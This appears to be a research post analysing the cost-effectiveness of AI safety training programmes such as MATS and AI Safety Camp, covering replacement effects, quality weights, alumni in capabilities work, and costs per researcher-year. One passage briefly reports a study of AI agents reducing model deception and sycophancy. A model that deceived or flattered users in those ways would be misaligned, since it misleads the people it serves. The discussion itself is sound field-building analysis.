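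References raise a similar concern. In one MATS cohort, fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Fellows with a reference from a machine learning academic averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. People from safety organisations may train better fellows, or mentors may prefer fellows who already think as they do. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing whether a fellow had a safety reference did not improve predictions of mentor ratings based on reviewers' scores. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the reviewers scored applicants' motivation for AI safety and may share the mentors' preferences.

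Baig and colleagues recorded researchers' discussions and found that about 23% of disagreements arose from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Only 17% arose because someone had misread the text. Adding more assessors from the same research group would reduce misreadings but leave their shared assumptions in place.

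An analyst who multiplies such ratings by a separate weight for research topic may count the same opinion twice. For example, an assessor might rate someone highly because they study trojans, and the model might then multiply that rating by 10 for the same reason.

A funder's ratings of researchers can also become circular. A grant gives its winner time to do research, contacts and a stronger CV, all of which make that person look more impressive when the funder next rates people in the field. The funder may then count the person's high weight as evidence that its grants reach the best people. The 2020 survey's respondent weights were open to this problem because they came from the funder's own advisers. In the Dutch grant study, narrow winners later won more funding without a jump in citations. A weight based on later grants would therefore have reflected the first funder's decision rather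 than a difference in quality.

A funder can test for these problems by asking researchers with opposing views to rate samples of people's work with names, employers and past grants removed. If the ratings change a lot when assessors see the names, or depend on the assessor's views, the funder should rely on them less.

### Why funders should still use weights

An unweighted count still judges quality, because it gives every researcher a weight of 1. It also gives a programme more credit for admitting more people, however little they go on to produce. A funder who knows that ratings are unreliable can use weights closer to 1 instead of dropping them.

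If ratings and the logarithm of quality both follow bell curves, the right size depends on the correlation between them, r. For two people whose ratings differ by d standard deviations, the expected ratio of their output is:

expected ratio = e^(r × σ × d)

Suppose σ is 1.5, and compare someone rated one standard deviation above average with someone rated one below, so d is 2. If ratings were perfect, we would expect the first person to produce 20 times as much as the second. At a correlation of 0.5, where ratings explain 25% of the variation, the ratio falls to 4.5. At 0.25, it is 2.1, which is still too large to ignore.

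80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. With the physicists' spread, moving from the 80th to the 95th only doubles output. With σ at 1.5, it more than triples output, but only if we know the person's percentile for certain. Daniel and Todd still think it is often reasonable to act as if a few people will predictably produce far more than others, although their review made them slightly less confident that large predictable differences are widespread.

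At a correlation of 0.5 and a σ of 1.5, the fellowship that adds four researchers is a better grant than the one that adds ten if its researchers' ratings average more than 1.2 standard deviations higher. With the physicists' narrower spread, the gap would have to be 2.1 standard deviations, which few programmes could achieve when recruiting from the same pool of applicants.

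## Whether more researchers means more progress on alignment

A funder can estimate how much labour a grant adds by counting the additional researchers, allowing for replacement and weighting them by quality. That labour may advance alignment a lot or very little, depending on what the researchers work on and who is already working on it.

### From headcount to output

To justify counting researchers in their assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin borrowed a simple formula from economic models of growth:

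field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort covers things like weekly working hours. Productivity is the quality of the work a researcher does in a given time. Allocation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the field matches researchers to projects.

They concentrated on headcount because, unlike hours worked, productivity and allocation, it can grow without limit. A day has only so many hours, researchers can only become so productive, and allocation cannot exceed 1. They also doubted that a camp lasting a few weeks could change those three factors for long.

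The doubt about short camps is reasonable, but limits only matter when a field is close to them. If poor allocation currently halves the output of AI safety research, fixing it would achieve as much as doubling the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones made the point about limits when asking what can sustain growth indefinitely. Over shorter periods, factors with a limit can matter just as much as those without one. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) estimates that education and skills account for about a quarter of recent US growth, compared with about a fifth for population growth.

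The formula also implies that twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Jones allows for duplicated work:

growth rate of knowledge = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers and A is the existing stock of ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) measures how quickly new advances get harder to find. For a given stock of ideas, output is proportional to R^λ. If λ is 0.5, 10% more researchers produce 4.9% more output (1.1^0.5 = 1.049). The marginal researcher adds λ times the average researcher's output, or half of it in this example.

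| λ | Where the value comes from | Gain from 10% more researchers | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holton and Yagudin's formula | 10% | 100% |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 7.4% | 68% |
| 0.5 | Square-root rule | 4.9% | 41% |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | 1.9% | 15% |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 to project technological progress. The lowest value comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), which averaged earlier estimates. It found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by labour.

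Nobody appears to have estimated λ for AI safety. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that economists usually measure research output by patents or productivity growth, and that both measures have problems. Alignment has no equivalent measure, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

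One reason to expect a fairly high λ is that, as Holton and Yagudin note, many open questions in AI safety have no funded researcher, so a newcomer can easily avoid duplicating someone else's work. But newcomers also need direction, and MATS said in a comment on their assessment that the field's "carrying capacity" depends largely on how many people can plan and lead useful projects. Several MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit the programme with helping them become research leads. If MATS is right, a fellowship that develops mentors also helps the field make better use of other researchers, a benefit that counting its fellows leaves out.

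Diminishing returns apply about equally to all programmes that train people for the same work, so they barely affect the ranking of those programmes. They matter more when a funder compares training researchers with something else, such as policy work. They also overlap with the research discount rate. If the field grows by 21% a year and λ is 0.5, the value of a marginal researcher falls by about 9% a year. The Center for AI Safety justified its 20% discount partly by saying that early work faces less competition. An analyst who applies both adjustments in full therefore counts the effect of crowding twice.

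### Which problems people work on

Crowding depends on both the number of researchers and how they are spread across topics. Suppose 90 people work on one research agenda and 10 on another, and output in each rises with the square root of headcount. Ten more people would add 0.5 units of output to the larger agenda or 1.3 to the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller agenda is therefore better unless it is less than about 40% as important.

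Fellowships may well send people into a research area that is already crowded. MATS found that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to stay in research. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that also improves their products.

AI tools may add to the clustering. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of research topics by 4.6%. Work moves towards the areas with the most data, which in alignment could mean problems that already have a public benchmark.

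A funder could pay for mentors in neglected areas, but would first have to decide which areas are worth pursuing. The Center for AI Safety's relevance weights express that judgement as a number, but experts disagree about it. Many research plans also depend on later work succeeding. One MATS alumnus wanted to break neural networks down into parts so that interpretability research could start properly. That would allow proper research on the foundations of agency, and then on alignment. If each of those three steps had an even chance of success, the plan would work one time in eight, but a count of researcher-years would still give it full credit from the first day.

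### Alumni who make AI more powerful

Some graduates of these programmes go on to speed up AI development. In MATS's survey of its first four programmes, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. Including two late respondents who also did would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it leaves out other late replies. Chris Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of fellows from nine fellowships, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though some of them may do security or policy work.

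In 2026, a commenter from MATS said that MATS's career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The survey implies a much more favourable ratio of 56 to 1. Alumni who had moved to capabilities may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme, so a funder should give more weight to the career data.

MATS argued in 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If so, the programme adds few people to capabilities research, and it does extra good whenever it persuades someone to switch to safety. But one alumnus said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

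MATS also guessed that one more typical scholar in safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work has little effect and safety has more easy problems left. The commenter from MATS now puts the break-even point closer to 100. If the programme adds eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

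Another defence is that a programme can improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers even if half its alumni go into capabilities. A reader of Bergal's essay imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

The argument works if capabilities research alone sets the deadline. Suppose dangerous AI requires K units of capabilities research, and capabilities researchers produce C units a year. The deadline is then K / C years away. Safety researchers who produce S units a year will finish this much before it:

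safety research completed = S × K / C

For a given K, only the ratio of S to C matters. If output is proportional to headcount, the programme in the example raises total output by 43%, even though the deadline arrives 5% sooner.

But some of what makes AI safer takes calendar time, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties and building public understanding. If the deadline were three years away, the programme would leave about seven weeks less for that work. That may be worth it for 43% more safety research. However, a very harmful programme can also improve the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. One that sent 500 people to safety and 2,500 to capabilities would improve it from 10:1 to 8.3:1, but would bring the deadline forward by seven months.

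How much the pace of AI matters compared with the amount of safety research is still an open question. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated which deserves more money and effort. Their positions moved much closer together, but they said the choice was not obvious. It may also be impossible to separate safety research completely from AI progress. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, and that he wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. A funder should therefore look at the absolute number of alumni in capabilities work as well as the ratio of safety to capabilities work.

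Neither figure accounts for the rare person who founds a major AI company. Another commenter on Bergal's essay argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as products of earlier efforts to build the field, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Others replied that they also created a movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously, and that the world would have been less prepared for those risks without it. They also thought new programmes would speed up AI much less than earlier efforts had, because so many other people now work on it.

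### Work that produces no research

Researcher-years leave out work such as drafting AI legislation, running safety organisations and explaining the risks to the public, which some people think matters more than research. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that very little of safety workers' impact comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake. The commenter also thought safety workers could have an impact by building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. They considered most current alignment work useless, as they would expect of most work in any field, but thought a few neglected projects deserved substantial investment.

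The reply was that research ability matters even for people who have their impact in other ways. Mentors and collaborators gain little from working with someone who cannot contribute to research, so that person gets fewer opportunities. This may be true inside a research organisation, but the person who made the argument agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications.

Even research fellowships lead to work other than research. One MATS alumnus planned to stay in US government AI policy. Another got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser decided to offer a course on safety. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field's academic roots lead it to reward original research more than building organisations. Paying programmes for each researcher-year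 they produce would reinforce that preference.

A funder can count work other than research by weighting each year of it relative to a year of research. If one fellowship produces ten researchers and another produces six researchers and six policy staff, the second is better when a year of policy work is worth more than two-thirds of a year of research. The weight is a guess, but leaving policy work out gives it a weight of zero, which almost nobody believes is right.

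### What people add when AI does research

One reader guessed that half of the next year's newcomers would always lag behind AI systems, and expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028. That reader would already put less effort into the earliest stages of training. People who know little about AI safety might only be able to manage a group of AI agents, and another agent could soon do that too.

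Others replied that newcomers no longer need five years of experience, because AI tools help fill the gaps in their knowledge.

Both sides could be right about the tools, because higher output doesn't always mean a larger contribution. Suppose a newcomer used to produce 2 units of research a year and now produces 11 with AI tools, but the AI systems could produce 10 without the newcomer. The newcomer's output has risen more than fivefold, but their contribution has fallen from 2 units to 1.

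Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark results to improve the method. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

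The best AI-designed methods beat the researchers' methods. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The researchers might have done better with several weeks instead of eight hours. Even so, a fellowship that mainly prepares people to improve scores on established safety benchmarks trains them for work that AI can already do well.

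Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems partly because a benchmark can show whether a solution works. They contrast these with problems whose answers people cannot easily check, such as how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. People also chose the problems and designed the experiment, which came out of a training programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and making particular AI systems more aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Employers' demand for people who can frame a research agenda suggests judgement about what to study is still scarce.

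*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) shows how this could make some people more valuable. Let ν (nu) be the share of a project that needs new human thinking and N the number of AI agents sharing the rest:

speed-up = 1 / [ν + (1 − ν) / N]

If new thinking makes up a fifth of a project (ν = 1/5), 100 agents speed it up 4.8 times, and no number of agents can speed it up more than five times. Someone who can do the new thinking could complete nearly five times as many projects, while someone who can only do the other four-fifths adds almost nothing. The paper's simulations illustrate this model but don't test it on real research, and ν may shrink as AI improves.

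The value of human work could also rise and fall. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), each new generation of AI quickly makes the advances within its reach and then runs into diminishing returns, after which spending money on human researchers becomes worthwhile again.

These possibilities make a career's length a poor guide to its value. If AI takes over a newcomer's work after a year, a six-year career contributes only one year of work. If the newcomer can direct AI systems and so contributes twice as much as before throughout the six years, the career contributes the equivalent of 12 years.

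### Other measures of success

A funder can also look at what alumni have achieved:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs | Finished work that others can check | Confidential work, policy, and whether the research helps |
| New organisations | Jobs and research agendas that alumni create | Whether someone else would have founded them |
| Expert panels | Quality, harm and work outside research | Anything the panel's shared assumptions hide |
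| People in key posts | Influence inside governments and AI companies | What people do with it, and who else would have had the job |

Research outputs are the easiest to count, but the total depends on which outputs qualify. In MATS's 2025 survey, 75% of respondents from cohort 7.1 had published something since the programme, while 30% had a paper at a leading conference. Publication counts can also miss research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that traditional peer review cannot keep up with the field, and that people who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. A rising count may also be weak evidence of progress, because AI tools make papers quicker to produce.

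New organisations are rare and easy to count twice. In 2023, MATS named three teams started by its alumni: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Safety Camp also lists founders of Apollo and Leap Labs among its alumni.

Lists of people in key posts should include details of each person's role. MATS's survey reports how many alumni work at frontier labs, but its published breakdown doesn't separate people who test models for dangerous behaviour from people who make them more powerful.

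Of the four, only an expert panel could compare a paper with a new law or subtract points for harm. As with quality ratings, panellists should hold opposing views and score people without knowing where they trained. They could rate a random sample of alumni from several programmes, including people who left the field, and the funder could publish the spread of scores. This would cost more than counting papers, but a sample of 50 careers would be small enough for the panel to read the alumni's actual work.

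## Costs, and a complete calculation for one fellowship

A funder calculates the cost per researcher-year by dividing the cost of a fellowship by the number of researcher-years it adds. The grant is usually smaller than the full cost, because mentors, fellows and later employers also cover part of it.

### What belongs in the cost

Staff are often the largest cost. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar that its bootcamps spend the most on people, including teachers, assistants and a cook, followed by the venue. Programmes that need experienced managers pay much more. Kairos is offering base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 for senior roles, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

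Residential fellowships add the cost of stipends, housing, meals, travel, desks and computing. Computing used to be a small item, but MATS now offers technical fellows up to $48,000 of computing over three months, compared with a stipend of about $19,000.

Mentors' time rarely appears in a budget because many mentors volunteer. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Over 12 weeks that is at least 12 hours per fellow, not counting time the mentor spends reading drafts or applications. A funder should subtract this time from the research the fellowship adds, since the mentor would probably have spent it on research. But MATS told Holton and Yagudin that fellows boost their mentors' own research, so subtracting every hour overstates the loss.

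Fellows give up other work too. MATS said that many of its fellows had highly paid industry jobs, or could have had them, and accepted stipends worth $30 to $50 an hour. Someone who could earn $100 an hour and takes $40 gives up $28,800 over 12 full-time weeks. The funder doesn't pay this, so it belongs only in an estimate of the cost to society. That estimate should add the $28,800 to the stipend, for a total of $48,000, which is what the person could have earned. Adding the stipend to the $48,000 would count the stipend twice.

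Applying also takes time. If the 2,203 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 each spent five hours on it, they spent more than five working years in total, though little of that time would otherwise have gone to safety research.

### What programmes publish

ML4Good's average budget is about €30,000 for a bootcamp of some 20 people, or €1,500 per participant. The cheapest bootcamp cost €22,000 for 20 people. Another cost about €40,000 and was planned for 30, but only 26 came, which raised the cost per participant from about €1,330 to €1,540. ML4Good also had two full-time staff, and Oliveira did not say whether the €30,000 includes their salaries. If it doesn't, and each staff member costs €60,000 a year, spreading their salaries over 12 bootcamps adds €500 per participant, for a total of €2,000.

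AI Safety Camp runs online. In one budget, its organisers planned to spend $313,000 on about 160 people, including $126,000 to pay three organisers for six months and $185,000 for stipends.

Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, publishes only what it gives fellows. In summer 2026, fellows received £6,000 or £8,000 depending on seniority, plus travel, weekday meals, and up to £2,000 for housing.

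In the November 2025 thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, Kidd wrote that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. That figure is probably already too low. MATS advertised a summer 2026 package that included a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, but in winter 2027 the stipend and computing alone could come to about $67,000 for a technical fellow. The $40,800 may also leave out extensions. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, and the stipend of $7,680 a month adds between $46,000 and $92,000.

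| Programme | Cost per participant | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | €1,500 | Average budget of a bootcamp |
| AI Safety Camp | $2,000 | Planned average, with stipends |
| Pivotal | £6,000–10,000 | Stipend and housing only |
| MATS | $40,800 | One additional fellow, as of 2025 |

These figures can't be used to rank the programmes, because they cover different things and because a week of training should have different effects from three months of supervised research.

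### Average and marginal cost

Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of participants. Marginal cost is what one more participant adds to the total. The marginal cost is lower than the average when a programme has already paid for its director, website and selection process, but it can be higher if expansion requires a new building or another manager.

AI Safety Camp has published an unusually clear schedule. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, told donors how many projects the 11th camp could run at four levels of funding:

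| Total raised | Projects | Average cost per project | Cost of each extra project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | 25 | $1,600 | $1,700 |
| $70,000 | 35 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | $7,500 | $46,000 |

The last $230,000 adds only five projects because most of it pays stipends to participants who would otherwise have worked unpaid. Whether it is worth giving depends on how many participants would drop out or do less without a stipend, which the number of projects doesn't measure.

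Extra money may also add no participants. For the following camp, Ellen asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic operations (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*). The next $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and perhaps hire someone.

A funder deciding whether a programme should exist needs to know the total cost that closing it would save. For an expansion, the funder needs to know the marginal cost and how much research the extra participants, who may be weaker than the rest, would add. MATS planned to grow from 100 to 120 fellows per cohort. At $40,800 each, the 20 extra fellows would cost $816,000. The funder should compare that with what those 20 would achieve, because the average for all 120 includes people MATS would have taken anyway.

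Past costs can be a poor guide to future costs when a programme changes. Kairos originally designed its programmes to have a low marginal cost per participant, but it now plans to hire research managers for SPAR and be less frugal with things like computing. Dividing its new $50 million by the 80 or so people it has traced into full-time jobs gives $625,000, which is not a valid cost per researcher because the money is for the next two years and the results are from the last two.

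### Who pays for the years that follow

A fellowship ends after a few months, but the research it is meant to produce requires years of salaries. Holton and Yagudin point out that if a government or company pays those salaries, the fellowship's funder gets the later research "for free". If the same funder pays them, it has to choose between funding new researchers and funding more projects by established ones.

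Researchers' pay is high compared with the cost of training them. In 2024, Holton and Yagudin estimated annual pay at about $60,000 for a junior independent researcher and $200,000 to $300,000 for technical staff at private organisations. Including equity, pay could reach $1 million at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Both arrangements are common. The UK government took on the cost of Alexandra Souly's work when she joined the AI Security Institute. MATS, however, said that in its early years 63% of its scholars applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme. Of those applicants, 85% succeeded, so more than half of all scholars moved directly from one grant to another.

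An alumni organisation can cost far more than the fellowship that helped start it. Timaeus, which a MATS alumnus co-founded, began with a $143,000 grant in 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* reports that Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The research may well be worth the money, but it is an additional cost to Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS.

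When a funder has a fixed budget, a new researcher's grant also displaces another project. One commenter on Holton and Yagudin's assessment noted that this is usually the project closest to the funding bar, even if the new one is the best on the list. The gain is then the difference in value between the two projects, which will be small if the new researcher is only just good enough to fund and large if many good proposals are competing with weak ones.

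### The calculation, with invented numbers

A hypothetical three-month fellowship takes 40 people and costs $2 million. Later, 70% of its alumni work in AI safety. Each new researcher contributes four discounted years, meaning their whole career is worth as much as four years of work today. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20%, a career of just over seven years that starts immediately would be worth that much. All the numbers in this example, here and below, are invented.

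In its publicity, the fellowship might take credit for all 28 alumni in the field, or 112 researcher-years at about $18,000 per year. But suppose 50% of similar applicants enter the field without the fellowship. Then 20 of the 28 would have joined anyway, and 8 are additional. If other people would have done half of the work those 8 do, the fellowship adds the equivalent of 4 researchers, or 16 researcher-years.

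The other 20 enter half a year early, which adds 10 years of work, or 5 after the same adjustment for replacement. This brings the total to 21 years. The funder judges that a typical alumnus produces 0.7 times as much as a standard researcher, so the total falls to 14.7 quality-adjusted years.

The fellowship also takes 60 hours from each of 20 mentors, for a total of 1,200 hours, or 0.6 of a working year. Because the mentors are experienced, the funder weights their time by 5 and subtracts 3 years.

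| After each step | Years added | Cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alumni in the field | 112 | $2 million | $18,000 |
| Only additional entrants | 32 | $2 million | $63,000 |
| Replacement | 16 | $2 million | $125,000 |
| Earlier entry | 21 | $2 million | $95,000 |
| Quality weight | 14.7 | $2 million | $136,000 |
| Mentors' time | 11.7 | $2 million | $171,000 |
| Later salaries | 11.7 | $5.15 million | $440,000 |

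The last row applies if the same funder must also pay $150,000 for each of the 21 added years. The funder doesn't need to add salaries for work that others would have done in the same jobs, because it would have paid those salaries anyway.

Even $440,000 may be too low. Charging $150,000 per discounted year assumes that money loses value as fast as research does, at 20% a year. Four discounted years take just over seven years of employment. If the funder counts the salary for each of those seven years in full, the cost rises to about $605,000 per quality-adjusted year.

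Expanding the fellowship could cost less per researcher-year than starting it. If $800,000 of the $2 million is fixed and each fellow costs another $30,000, ten more fellows would cost $300,000. If they did as well as the first 40, they would add 2.9 researcher-years at about $103,000 per year, before later salaries. If they added only half as much, each year would cost about $205,000, more than the original average.

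### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. Every row except the one for later salaries assumes that someone else pays those salaries.

| Input | Range, best to worst | Cost per year | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.2 to 0.8 | $97,000–$694,000 | 7.1 |
| Quality weight | 1.4 to 0.35 | $76,000–$460,000 | 6.1 |
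| Share who would enter anyway | 35% to 65% | $105,000–$460,000 | 4.4 |
| Discounted years per new entrant | 5 to 1 | $138,000–$606,000 | 4.4 |
| Later salaries the funder pays | None to all | $171,000–$440,000 | 2.6 |
| Time saved by early entrants | 12 months to none | $132,000–$244,000 | 1.9 |
| Programme cost | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $128,000–$214,000 | 1.7 |
| Weight for mentors' time | 1 to 10 | $142,000–$230,000 | 1.6 |

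The order depends partly on how wide the ranges are. Someone who was sure that replacement lay between 0.4 and 0.6 would rank it much lower. But the wide ranges near the top are hard to narrow. Comparing one cohort of 40 fellows with 40 near misses would measure the 20-point gap in placement only to within about 21 points either way, so the result would not rule out that the fellowship brought in nobody new. Programmes have published almost nothing about replacement.

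Small errors in the placement rates also cause proportionally larger errors in the cost per researcher-year, because the number of additional entrants is the difference between two larger numbers. Cutting the budget by a tenth would lower the cost from $171,000 to $154,000 per researcher-year, while raising the share of alumni in the field by a tenth, from 70% to 77%, would lower it to $128,000.

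Subtracting mentors' time has a similar effect. At a replacement factor of 0.9, the alumni add slightly less research than the mentors give up, so the fellowship produces a small net loss of research, whatever it costs.

### Using ranges instead of single numbers

Several inputs could be wrong at once. If each input in the first three rows of the table is equally likely to take its best, original or worst value, there are 27 possible combinations. The fellowship's total ranges from −1.5 to 68 quality-adjusted years, and three combinations are net losses. Ranked by total, the middle 17 combinations range from 2.9 to 20.5 years, at a cost of $694,000 to $97,000 per quality-adjusted year.

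The median result is 8.8 years and the mean is 14.2. The mean is higher because a few combinations of good values multiply into very large totals. Dividing the cost by the mean gives $141,000 per year. This figure is more useful to a funder who makes many such grants and can accept that most will do worse than average. Averaging the 27 cost-per-year figures instead would be misleading, because a result close to zero years has an enormous cost per year and would dominate the average.

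These results also assume that the three inputs vary independently, but they may not. The best fellows are probably the most likely to enter the field without help. If the highest quality weight always goes with the highest share who would enter anyway, and the lowest with the lowest, the mean falls to 10.5 years and the cost rises to $191,000. A funder with more than three values for each input can draw thousands of random combinations by computer, but still has to decide which inputs are correlated.

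### Comparing the fellowship with an existing researcher

The $18,000 figure counts people who would have joined the field anyway and leaves out fellows' later salaries, so it is unfair to compare it with the $80,000 that Holton and Yagudin estimated for a year of an existing researcher's work. That comparison makes the fellowship look more than four times as cost-effective.

A fair comparison applies the same tests to both grants. Suppose an established researcher with a quality weight of 1 costs $150,000 a year and would stop working on safety without the money. If the funder would also have to pay the fellowship alumni's salaries, the researcher is the much better choice, at $150,000 per year compared with $440,000 for the fellowship. If other employers would pay the alumni, the fellowship's figure falls to $171,000 and the two options are close.

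If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have funded the researcher, each additional year costs $300,000, unless the other funder spends the money it saves on more safety research. The fellowship is cheaper in this case if its funder expects to pay less than about half of the alumni's later salaries.

The researchers being compared should also have similar working conditions. MATS pointed out that independent researchers cost less than those in organisations, partly because organisations pay for overheads that make their staff more productive. A funder who compares an $80,000 independent grant with a $150,000 post should allow for that extra output.

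The comparison also requires good researchers who lack funding. MATS considered mentorship scarcer than money, and thought that giving its whole budget to independent researchers would achieve substantially less than running its programme. An AI Safety Camp organiser agreed about MATS's existing fellows, but was less sure how MATS compared with funding researchers in places cheaper than London and the Bay Area. If no suitable researchers are waiting for grants, the alternative to training is to attract experienced people from other work. That could cost the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year per person, judging by Anthropic's offers to professors and senior engineers.
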